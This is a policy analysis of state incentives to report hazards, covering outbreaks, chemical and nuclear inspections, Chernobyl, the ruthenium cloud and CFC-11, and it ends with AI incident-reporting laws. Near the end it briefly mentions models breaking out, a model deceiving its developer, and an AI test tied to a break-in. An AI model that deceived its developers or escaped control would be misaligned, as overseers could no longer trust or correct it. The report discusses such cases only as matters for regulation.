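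*T* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*

Here *y* is the harm an epidemic would do at home, *p*(0) is the chance of an epidemic without help, and *p*(*c*) is the chance with help of amount *c*. Suppose an epidemic would do harm of 400 and help cuts its chance from 50% to 20%. Help is then worth 120, so the government reports the outbreak despite a trade loss of 100. If help cuts the chance only to 30%, it is worth 80, and the government keeps quiet.

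In this model, trading partners react more harshly to a positive result from a better diagnostic test because it is more convincing. A government that expects this reaction may report less and also spend less on looking for outbreaks. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that the government already knows about them. Rumours can cause the same problem, but Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, consider them less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure.

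They also found that some sanctions can encourage reporting. If trading partners already avoid a country because they suspect it hides outbreaks, it loses less by reporting one. Sanctions proportional to an outbreak's size when the government reports it would reward speed, because outbreaks start small, but the southern African bans did not work this way.

Both models treat the state as a single decision-maker, and the simple one also leaves out time. A hidden outbreak keeps growing, and if a government is caught hiding one, people may not believe its next denial. A government may also be unsure whether it has an outbreak, as Wuhan's doctors were in December 2019.

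### Officials who hide news from their capital

A national government with good reason to report may have nothing to send, because a local official has already made the same calculation and decided not to report. For a city official, *T* might be a lost promotion or a cancelled conference, and *q* the chance that the capital finds out. Think Global Health notes that raising an alarm can damage an official's career, especially if the alarm turns out to be false. Foreign aid paid to the national government does little to reduce that risk for the official.

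This also happens outside China. Think Global Health cites research in which hospital managers in Brazil reportedly suppressed reports of infections spreading in their wards, and farmers in the Netherlands hesitated to report animal diseases for fear of blame. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, based on the experience of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, and shortages of staff and laboratories.

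Punishing local officials may not stop them from hiding outbreaks. Dismissing a mayor after an outbreak deters concealment only if other mayors believe the mayor could have kept the job by reporting early. If they think any outbreak will end their careers, they have more reason to hide the next one.

After SARS, China tried to bypass local officials with an online system that let hospitals report unusual cases directly to the national disease control centre. According to the official chronology of COVID-19, the first report still went to a district office.

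## Chemical and nuclear declarations checked by inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states must declare what they have, and inspectors then go and check. No inspection follows when a country files a biological return or notifies WHO of an outbreak. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects under the chemical convention, which has been in force since 1997, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects under the nuclear treaty. Inspectors have exposed false declarations under both treaties, but they have been better at showing that a declaration is incomplete than at finding what it leaves out.

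### What states declare about chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it. Members must make two kinds of initial declaration, then report on their chemical industry every year.

| Declaration | What it covers | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| First, on weapons | Stocks, production plants since 1946, old or abandoned weapons, plans for destruction | 30 days after the convention takes effect for the state |
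| First, on industry | Plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and many ordinary organic chemical plants | The same 30 days |
| Yearly, on the past | What those plants did in the previous year | Within 90 days of the end of the year |
| Yearly, on the future | Planned work with the more dangerous listed chemicals | 60 to 90 days before the year begins |

Chemical declarations cover industry because factories handle chemicals that can also be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in ballpoint ink and is one step away from mustard gas.

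OPCW inspectors visited every declared weapons site and watched the stocks being destroyed. Eight countries destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit factories, with at most five days' notice. They tour the plant, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and check that it isn't making banned agents. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 plants could be inspected. At that pace, inspectors would visit each plant about once every 20 years on average, although they go much more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

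Routine visits cover only declared sites, but a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory on as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, could expect a demand for an inspection in return, and would help to clear the accused if inspectors found nothing. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention without requesting an inspection of either, and a 1998 US law lets the president turn away inspectors on national security grounds. Supporters argue that the threat of a challenge deters cheating even if nobody uses it. That is possible, but after nearly thirty years without a request,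 a state that cheats would have little reason to worry.

### Late declarations and how they improved

Dozens of states missed the 30-day deadline for their first declarations, although they had a legal duty to meet it. Many were small countries with little chemical industry and no office to fill in the forms, but the most damaging delay was by the United States, which declared its weapons on time in 1997 but its chemical industry only in 2000. It had plenty of staff and money, but no legal power to make companies hand over the data until Congress passed a law in October 1998, and the detailed rules took another 14 months. Other governments complained that inspectors were visiting their companies while American competitors escaped inspection. A government that signed an AI agreement before it had the legal power to require reports from its own developers would be in the same position.

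Compliance improved after the members set deadlines and the OPCW began listing the states that had missed them. In October 2003 the members adopted an action plan that gave each state two years to set up a national office and pass the necessary laws. OPCW lawyers supplied model legislation and helped with drafting, and the secretariat reported each country's progress. By the end of the decade nearly every member had an office, and the share with laws covering all the main requirements had risen from about a third to nearly half. Punctuality also improved after the council asked in 2007 for regular reports on which states had filed their yearly declarations on time.

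The help, the deadlines and the lists came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. About half of the members still lacked full legislation years after the plan's two-year deadline.

The prospect of inspection may also have led India to admit, in its first declaration to the OPCW in June 1997, that it had a stockpile of chemical weapons. India had previously denied having such weapons and had joined Pakistan in renouncing them in a 1992 declaration. It later destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes under inspection. The convention made the admission easier because a state that admitted having chemical weapons had to destroy them but faced no further penalty.

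### Syria's declaration of 2013

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, about three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. According to OPCW (2023), Syria sent provisional lists of its agents, munitions and sites in September and early October, and filed its declaration on 23 October with help it had requested from the secretariat.

Ships took about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria, and other OPCW members destroyed them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production plants Syria declared. Even though Syria's declaration was false, it led to the removal of a large arsenal during a civil war.

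The inspectors soon noticed gaps, and in April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to pursue them. Syria's later admissions included several thousand munitions, another production plant, four more research sites and research on five undeclared agents, according to OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. In 2014 Syria also declared a ricin programme and said it had disposed of all the ricin before the convention took effect, according to Washington Examiner's *OPCW document*. This claim was hard to check because the site was in territory the government no longer controlled.

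In 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, called many of Syria's explanations "not scientifically or technically plausible" (Al-Bab, 2025). Syria had also declared that one plant had never been used to produce weapons, but the inspectors' analysis cast doubt on this (UN Geneva, 2021).

By January 2022 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, but 20 of the 24 issues the inspectors had raised were still open, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). By May 2026 the inspectors had raised 26 issues and closed seven, leaving 19 open. The number of amendments was therefore a poor measure of Syria's openness.

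In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had prepared chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria declared neither. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation, but Syria still did not make an honest declaration.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025. By March 2026 the OPCW had also started a complete inventory of the programme, according to OPCW (2026).

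By late May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four of them could be places Syria should have declared. At that rate, there would be roughly 20 such sites among the 100 or so locations, but this is only a rough guess. Inspectors probably visited the most suspicious places first, which would make the estimate too high, but they were still waiting for laboratory results that could raise it. At one location, samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

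The biggest find came that month, when a team discovered dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations in the centre and north of the country. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Flatoff (2026) links the discovery to the new government's pledge to help.

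Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes another production plant, an undeclared chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites that Syria had by then declared. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's current head, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November that a team had identified more equipment early that month, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that a Syrian minister had announced the day before that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification. It is unclear how this missile relates to the 42 bombs.

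Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that its findings needed careful, depoliticised checking. The new Syrian government has reasons to blame its predecessor, but the inspectors collected samples themselves, and the OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for ten years before that government took power.

In those ten years the assessment team made 25 trips, took more than 160 samples and interviewed more than 70 people. It could show that the declaration was wrong, and the OPCW never accepted it as complete. Even this was a big advance on the biological convention, which gave no one the job of judging the Soviet returns. Yet the team could not find weapons that the government was determined to hide. Inspectors had also missed weapons in Libya, which declared its chemical weapons in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities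 reported several hundred more munitions.

A willing government can also fail to keep track of what it inherits. In early 2026 the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. By May Syria had completed none of the steps that members had originally demanded before restoring its rights. Eyon (2026) reports in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* that the council restored them anyway in July, by consensus. This seems sensible, because penalising the new authorities for Assad's false declaration would have given them less reason to correct it.

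### How inspectors count nuclear material

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and keep reporting changes. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. When material crosses a border, the sender and the receiver both report it, so a false report by one should not match the other's.

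In plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid, inspectors use a material balance, much as the UN inspectors in Iraq did with growth medium:

*M* = (*B* + *R* − *S*) − *E*

*M* is the material unaccounted for, *B* is the stock at the start of the period, *R* is what the plant received or produced, *S* is what it shipped or used up, and *E* is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 950 and ends with 246. According to its records, 250 should remain, so *M* is 4 kilograms.

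That gap need not mean theft, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to pipes. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, or 1% of what the plant received, inspectors must set the alarm at about 16.5 kilograms to keep the chance of a false alarm at an honest plant to 5%. The alarm would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took at least about 33 kilograms, twice the threshold. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so someone could take several bombs' worth from this plant with a fair chance that the yearly balance would miss it. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

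Inspectors can check a state's declaration of nuclear fuel rods by counting the rods. This method works far less well for AI capabilities, because it depends on having something to count or weigh, and nobody has an equivalent unit for what an AI model can do.

### Iraq and North Korea

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year in the 1980s and found the declared material where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq accounted correctly for the material it declared but left the enrichment work out of its declarations.

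The programme came to light only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq at first denied everything, as it did with its biological weapons. In June 1991 inspectors saw trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base, and Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme in July. Documents that inspectors seized in September showed that it had also been designing a weapon.

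In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. The IAEA's samples indicated separations in at least three years. The agency knew that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea was hiding a few grams or several kilograms. It asked to visit two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separations. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

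### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Signing is voluntary, but a state that signs must declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due every year. These declarations give inspectors many more statements to compare with one another and with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records.

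Inspectors can also demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. There they can wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory that measures individual dust particles, because enriching uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean away.

Inspectors still have to interpret the traces. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had denied enriching any uranium. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA's later work largely supported this. But Iran had previously said that its centrifuges were developed domestically, so the swabs led to the discovery that this earlier statement was false. That autumn Iran also admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium.

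South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, when its first wider declaration was due, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It also acknowledged a plutonium experiment from 1982. The amounts were tiny, about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium. The government said it had not authorised the laser work and had learned of it while preparing the declaration.

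When South Korea came forward, its officials could already expect that inspectors with stronger powers would find out, so it would be too generous to call the disclosure spontaneous honesty. Years earlier, inspectors had found traces of plutonium near a research reactor in Seoul, and they had already asked to see the laser laboratory, at first without success. The IAEA's board criticised the failure to report but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. Disclosure therefore had fairly mild consequences, while hiding the work had become riskier. A state with a bomb programme to protect would have had much more to lose by disclosing.

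According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements by June 2025, and 144 of them also had a protocol in force. The EU told the agency's board that Guinea and Somalia have since joined.

The protocol changes what inspectors will vouch for. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, has 2024 figures for the 182 states that must declare all their nuclear material.

| States in 2024 | Inspectors found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use | They could vouch only for declared material | They drew no conclusion |
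|---|---|---|---|
| 137 with a protocol | 75 | 61 | 1 |
| 45 without one | 0 | 31 | 14 |

The IAEA gave its full assurance for 41% of these states. It was still evaluating whether the 61 in the middle column had undeclared material, which does not mean it especially suspected them. The 15 without any conclusion still used an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material, and most of them probably have nothing to hide.

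The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to declare everything. They voluntarily offer some civilian sites for inspection, and the inspectors' finding for 2024 covered material at only ten selected facilities across the five countries. The two countries that matter most for frontier AI have therefore accepted much lighter nuclear checks than they expect of others, though both have opened their chemical industries to the OPCW.

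Inspection costs little by military standards. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, and its safeguards work costs very roughly €160 million a year. The OPCW's entire budget is below €100 million. Inspectors also can't stop states from reporting late. In June 2026 Japan's mission in Vienna was still complaining to the IAEA's board about "delay or omission of reporting" by some states.

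### Iran's refusals

Inspectors can do very little if a state keeps them out. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time but never ratified it (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*.

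Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites since. IAEA (2026) reports that a new war in February 2026 stopped all inspections in the country for several months, and that by June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station. The agency has lost its unbroken record of where the declared material is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. Before the attacks, that material included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Even if inspectors return, they may struggle to tell whether any missing uranium is buried under rubble or hidden elsewhere.

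Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" because it had still not been allowed to inspect the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran disclosed the plant's existence, but nobody outside Iran can confirm what is in it without a visit.

The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the November board meeting, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador argued that holding Iran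 responsible amounts to blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Grossi is right that the safeguards agreement still binds Iran. But Iran's complaint is partly justified, because the attackers bombed sites that it had declared and opened to inspectors. Other governments may now worry that declaring a sensitive site makes it easier to attack. That fear cannot explain all of Iran's secrecy, though. Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002, and it told the IAEA about another at Fordow in 2009 only days before Western leaders announced it.

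## Nuclear accidents and ozone-depleting gases, which outsiders can detect

No government can keep radioactive dust or an industrial gas inside its borders the way Iran can keep inspectors out of a building. Other states can measure these substances from their own territory, with instruments the reporting state does not control. Nuclear accidents and the treaty that protects the ozone layer therefore show how governments report when they can't count on silence to hide what happened.

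### Chernobyl, April 1986

The Soviet Union announced the explosion at Chernobyl more than 67 hours after it happened and about six hours after Swedish scientists narrowed the source to five Soviet sites. The times below are in Moscow time, two hours ahead of Stockholm.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, about 1:30 am | Reactor four explodes |
| 27 April | Radiation starts to rise at some Swedish measuring stations |
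| 28 April, 9:30 am | A detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden reacts to an employee's shoes |
| About noon | Sweden's radiation protection institute hears of the alarm |
| About 3 pm | Swedish scientists report five candidate sites |
| 9 pm | Soviet television announces the accident |

Forsmark's managers at first feared that their own plant was leaking and sent about 800 people away, Kyiv Post recounts. Ruling this out took about three hours, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Readings were normal in Forsmark's reactor buildings and chimneys but abnormal at a research centre 200 km down the coast. Sweden's defence research institute then analysed an air filter from Stockholm, part of a network it ran to detect secret nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the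 air had come from the western Soviet Union, which left Chernobyl and four other nuclear sites as possible sources.

The conclusion was politically awkward. Frigyes Reisch, one of five nuclear inspectors who worked on the question that day, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that Swedish politicians had only ever debated the harm Swedish reactors might do to their neighbours. Detection also depended on people checking the instruments. Sweden had 25 permanent radiation stations dating from the bomb tests of the early 1960s. Some registered the cloud on 27 April, but officials began collecting the stations' data only after the alarm at Forsmark.

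A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear power, and all three told him they had no explanation, Schmemann reported that night in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. Some of those officials may have been telling the truth, since the head of the KGB told the country's leaders the same day that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. The leaders had also received bad information at first. The energy ministry initially reported to them that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 am and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

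The minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) suggest that Soviet leaders expected other countries to detect the Chernobyl accident, but not that Sweden forced them to announce it. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The leaders also knew that the cloud had reached Vilnius, close to the Baltic. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Nobody mentioned a Swedish enquiry, so the leaders may not have heard from Stockholm when they met.

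Dobrynin overestimated the Americans. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) cites a declassified memo showing that the CIA learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. UPI (1986) reported that the White House said it had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

The announcement was four sentences long. It named the plant and said a reactor was damaged, but gave no date and did not mention a release of radiation. A follow-up from the state news agency focused on accidents in the United States. When Soviet officials put the deaths at two, American intelligence agencies called the figure "preposterous", although two people had died on the first day. As with Iraq's last declaration, a true statement did little good because the government had a record of making false ones.

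Moscow also withheld the cause. By July, Soviet investigators had told the leadership that the reactor's design was dangerous. At an international meeting in Vienna in August, Soviet experts gave a long and fairly frank account of the accident, but they put most of the blame on the operators, a claim that other countries could not have checked with their air filters.

### The duty to notify

Sweden's energy minister complained that international agreements required a warning, but the worldwide rules in April 1986 were only guidelines. States then agreed on a binding treaty unusually quickly. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of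 a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The duty to notify falls on the state where the accident happens, or whose facility or activity causes it. It covers reactors of any kind, fuel plants, waste stores, transport, and radioactive materials in medicine, industry and spacecraft. The state must notify, directly or through the IAEA, other countries that the accident affects or may affect. It must give the accident's nature, time and exact place, then supply whatever information would help those countries limit the harm. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours.

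States have more discretion over whether to notify than over how quickly. A state must notify only if the accident has caused, or may cause, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another state". The government that had the accident judges this first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of any other accident, including one with a nuclear weapon, but they don't have to.

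Japan seems to have reported even the 2011 Fukushima disaster under the voluntary article. The IAEA writes in its technical account that Japan provided information in accordance with Article 3. If the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl did not trigger the binding duty, few accidents will, and states have rarely, if ever, used the mandatory article.

Japan's reporting was nonetheless extensive, and its early failures seem to have come mostly from a lack of capacity. The IAEA's seismic specialists raised the alarm 56 minutes after the earthquake, and the agency contacted the Japanese regulator before hearing from it. The regulator's first formal message named only the Onagawa plant. The second, four hours after the earthquake, added Fukushima Daiichi. The prime minister's emergency headquarters held much useful information but did not pass it to the IAEA because it was not an official contact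 point. Japan eventually sent more than 950 messages, and 37 other states supplied radiation measurements.

Those measurements could not show what was happening inside the reactors. The plant's operator did not acknowledge until May that the fuel had melted down, and in 2016 it admitted that it had deliberately avoided the word "meltdown".

Governments regularly use the voluntary route for smaller events. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), they reported 35 events through the agency's emergency website in the year to June 2025, and 54 states share routine radiation readings through the agency. Daily readings taken before an accident let neighbours recognise an abnormal reading.

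### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, but no government reported an accident. The amounts were far too small to hurt anyone in Europe.

Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, assembled about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout. The data came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They worked by elimination, as the Swedes had in 1986. A reactor accident would have released many radioactive elements, but this cloud contained almost only ruthenium, which suggested a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. They ruled out a satellite burning up on re-entry, and they ruled out Romania even though some of the highest readings came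 from there. The pattern of readings and winds pointed to the southern Urals, and possibly to Mayak, a large reprocessing complex.

Russia has never acknowledged an accident at Mayak. In November 2017 its weather service published high ruthenium readings from places nearby, but Rosatom, the state corporation that owns the complex, denied that anything had gone wrong. An international commission that included Russian members met twice in 2018 and concluded at the second meeting that it had too little data to verify any explanation, according to The Watchers (2019). The larger study was meant to supply the missing data, and it had enough to identify the region the ruthenium came from. It could not identify the building, the date of the failure or the people responsible, because the records needed for that are in Russia.

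Russia may not have broken the convention by staying silent. If the release posed no danger abroad, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, wherever the accident happened. The notification trigger lets a government leave a serious accident at home unreported if the wind dilutes the release enough to make it harmless to other countries.

### Detection, attribution and admission

Outsiders had overwhelming evidence of a release in 2017 and still got no confession. Three things that people often run together came apart:

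- Detection establishes that something happened. One good instrument can be enough.
- Attribution establishes where it happened and who caused it. It usually takes several kinds of evidence, and the answer may be a region or a short list.
- Admission is the responsible state's own acknowledgement. It depends on that state's interests as well as on the evidence.

Detection was enough for Sweden to test more of its milk and keep cows off contaminated grass. But preventing a repeat requires knowing the cause, which generally requires the cooperation of whoever had the accident.

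Admission came within three days in 1986 and has not come since 2017, and I think the stakes of denial explain most of that. 

The Soviet Union could not have sustained a denial of Chernobyl for more than a few days, because it had a burning reactor, tens of thousands of evacuees and a growing radioactive cloud. There was no visible disaster at Mayak, and foreign evidence established only that the release "possibly" came from there.

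In the incentive model of outbreak reporting, the chance of being found out is therefore the chance that others notice the event multiplied by the chance that they can trace it convincingly to one state. Suppose monitors are 95% likely to notice a cloud but only 50% likely to trace it. The chance of being found out is then about 48%, just below the 53% at which the government in the model's starting case would report. Better sensors could raise that figure only to 50%, while better tracing could nearly double it.

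Outsiders who detect an AI incident are likely to struggle to attribute it, too. If OpenAI had not traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests and said so, outsiders might have known about the attack but had only a list of suspects. A dangerous capability that nobody has used is even harder to detect, because it emits nothing that foreign instruments could measure.

### How ozone reporting became nearly universal

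The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. By 30 September each year, every member must report how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. Members must also report figures for a base year, which serve as the baseline for their required cuts.

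Around 1990, only about half of the members had sent complete data. Many developing countries had never counted their CFC imports, because customs officers recorded them together with other chemicals and often no official had the job of counting them. By the 2010s, more than 95% of the 197 members reported each year.

Three measures came in between, the first of which was funding. In 1990, richer members set up a fund that pays for a national ozone office in each developing country that wants one, and the office's staff compile the yearly data among other duties. This support continues from year to year, unlike the training workshops for biological returns, so the knowledge is less likely to be lost when one official leaves.

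The second was a threat to withdraw special treatment. Developing countries had ten extra years to make their cuts and could draw on the fund. In 1994 the members decided that a country provisionally given this treatment would lose it if it failed to report its base-year data within a year of the fund approving its national plan and its ozone office. It matters that countries got the means to report before they faced a penalty for not reporting.

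The third was a standing committee of ten members that reviews lapses. It asks the government concerned for an explanation and recommends a response. The yearly meeting of all members then adopts the response in a decision that names the country. The response is usually a request for a plan with dates, sometimes with offers of help. In the worst cases, members can suspend a country's treaty rights. In 1995 Russia told the other members in advance that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. It received international funding to close its factories, along with limits on its exports, and so fared better after its disclosure than Peru did after reporting cholera.

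The three measures overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The combination suits countries that want the fund's money. Losing developing-country treatment could not have been a penalty for the United States, which never had it.

### CFC-11, the declarations and the air

The declarations were badly wrong about CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, even though reporting was nearly complete. China reported that it had ended production in 2007, the remaining developing countries had to stop by 2010, and declared production worldwide was close to zero from 2006 on. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

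They can check this with a material balance, much like the one that exposed Iraq's growth medium, except that the store they measure is the atmosphere:

*E* = *B*/*τ* + Δ*B*

*E* is the year's emissions, *B* is the amount already in the air, *τ* is the gas's average lifetime of about 52 years, and Δ*B* is the change in *B* over the year, which is negative when the amount falls. In round numbers, the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 106,000 tonnes of it a year. If the amount in the air falls by 52,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have emitted 54,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 39,000 tonnes, emissions were 67,000 tonnes.

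In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported a change of this size in *Nature*. Emissions had averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. The estimated rise of 13,000 tonnes was uncertain by 5,000 either way, partly because shifts in air circulation also alter concentrations. Leaks from old products could not plausibly explain the rise, so the likely cause was new production that no state had declared. The source was in the northern hemisphere, because the gap in concentration between the two hemispheres had widened, and other measurements gave some evidence that it was in eastern Asia.

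Tracing the emissions took another year. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes when the wind blows from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards and found that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world, including western China, has no station close enough to detect it.

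| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Before the rise | During it | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 54,000 | 67,000 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | About 7,000 | 13,000 to 15,000 | 5,000 |

People on the ground provided information that air measurements could not. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China inspected more than a thousand businesses that summer, closed illegal production sites and later prosecuted offenders. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

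Emissions probably fell mostly because exposure led to enforcement, but production may have started to decline in 2017, before anyone published the evidence. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. The early decline may have happened because China was already cracking down on polluting factories. Foam made in those years may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of the gas in eastern China, and it will leak for decades.

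China admitted that some companies had broken the law but maintained that the quantities its inspectors found were much too small to explain the scientists' figures. The treaty's technical experts thought that the emissions implied tens of thousands of tonnes of new production a year. The Chinese government may not have known about most of this production, because illegal factories do not report their output. If so, its false declarations came from ignorance, and more pressure to report honestly would not have corrected them. China could still act on the foreign measurements without conceding that they were right.

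## What AI developers tell their own governments

A government can unknowingly file a false declaration about CFC-11 if illegal factories hide their output. Governments similarly depend on private companies for information about frontier AI, since companies build most of the models and keep most of the records.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out, and that governments want this to change. California, the European Union and China already require some reports, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

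### Triggers, deadlines and fines

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) | China (cybersecurity incident rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since November 2025 |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | Same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Harm to networks or data above a set severity |
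| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 1 to 4 hours |
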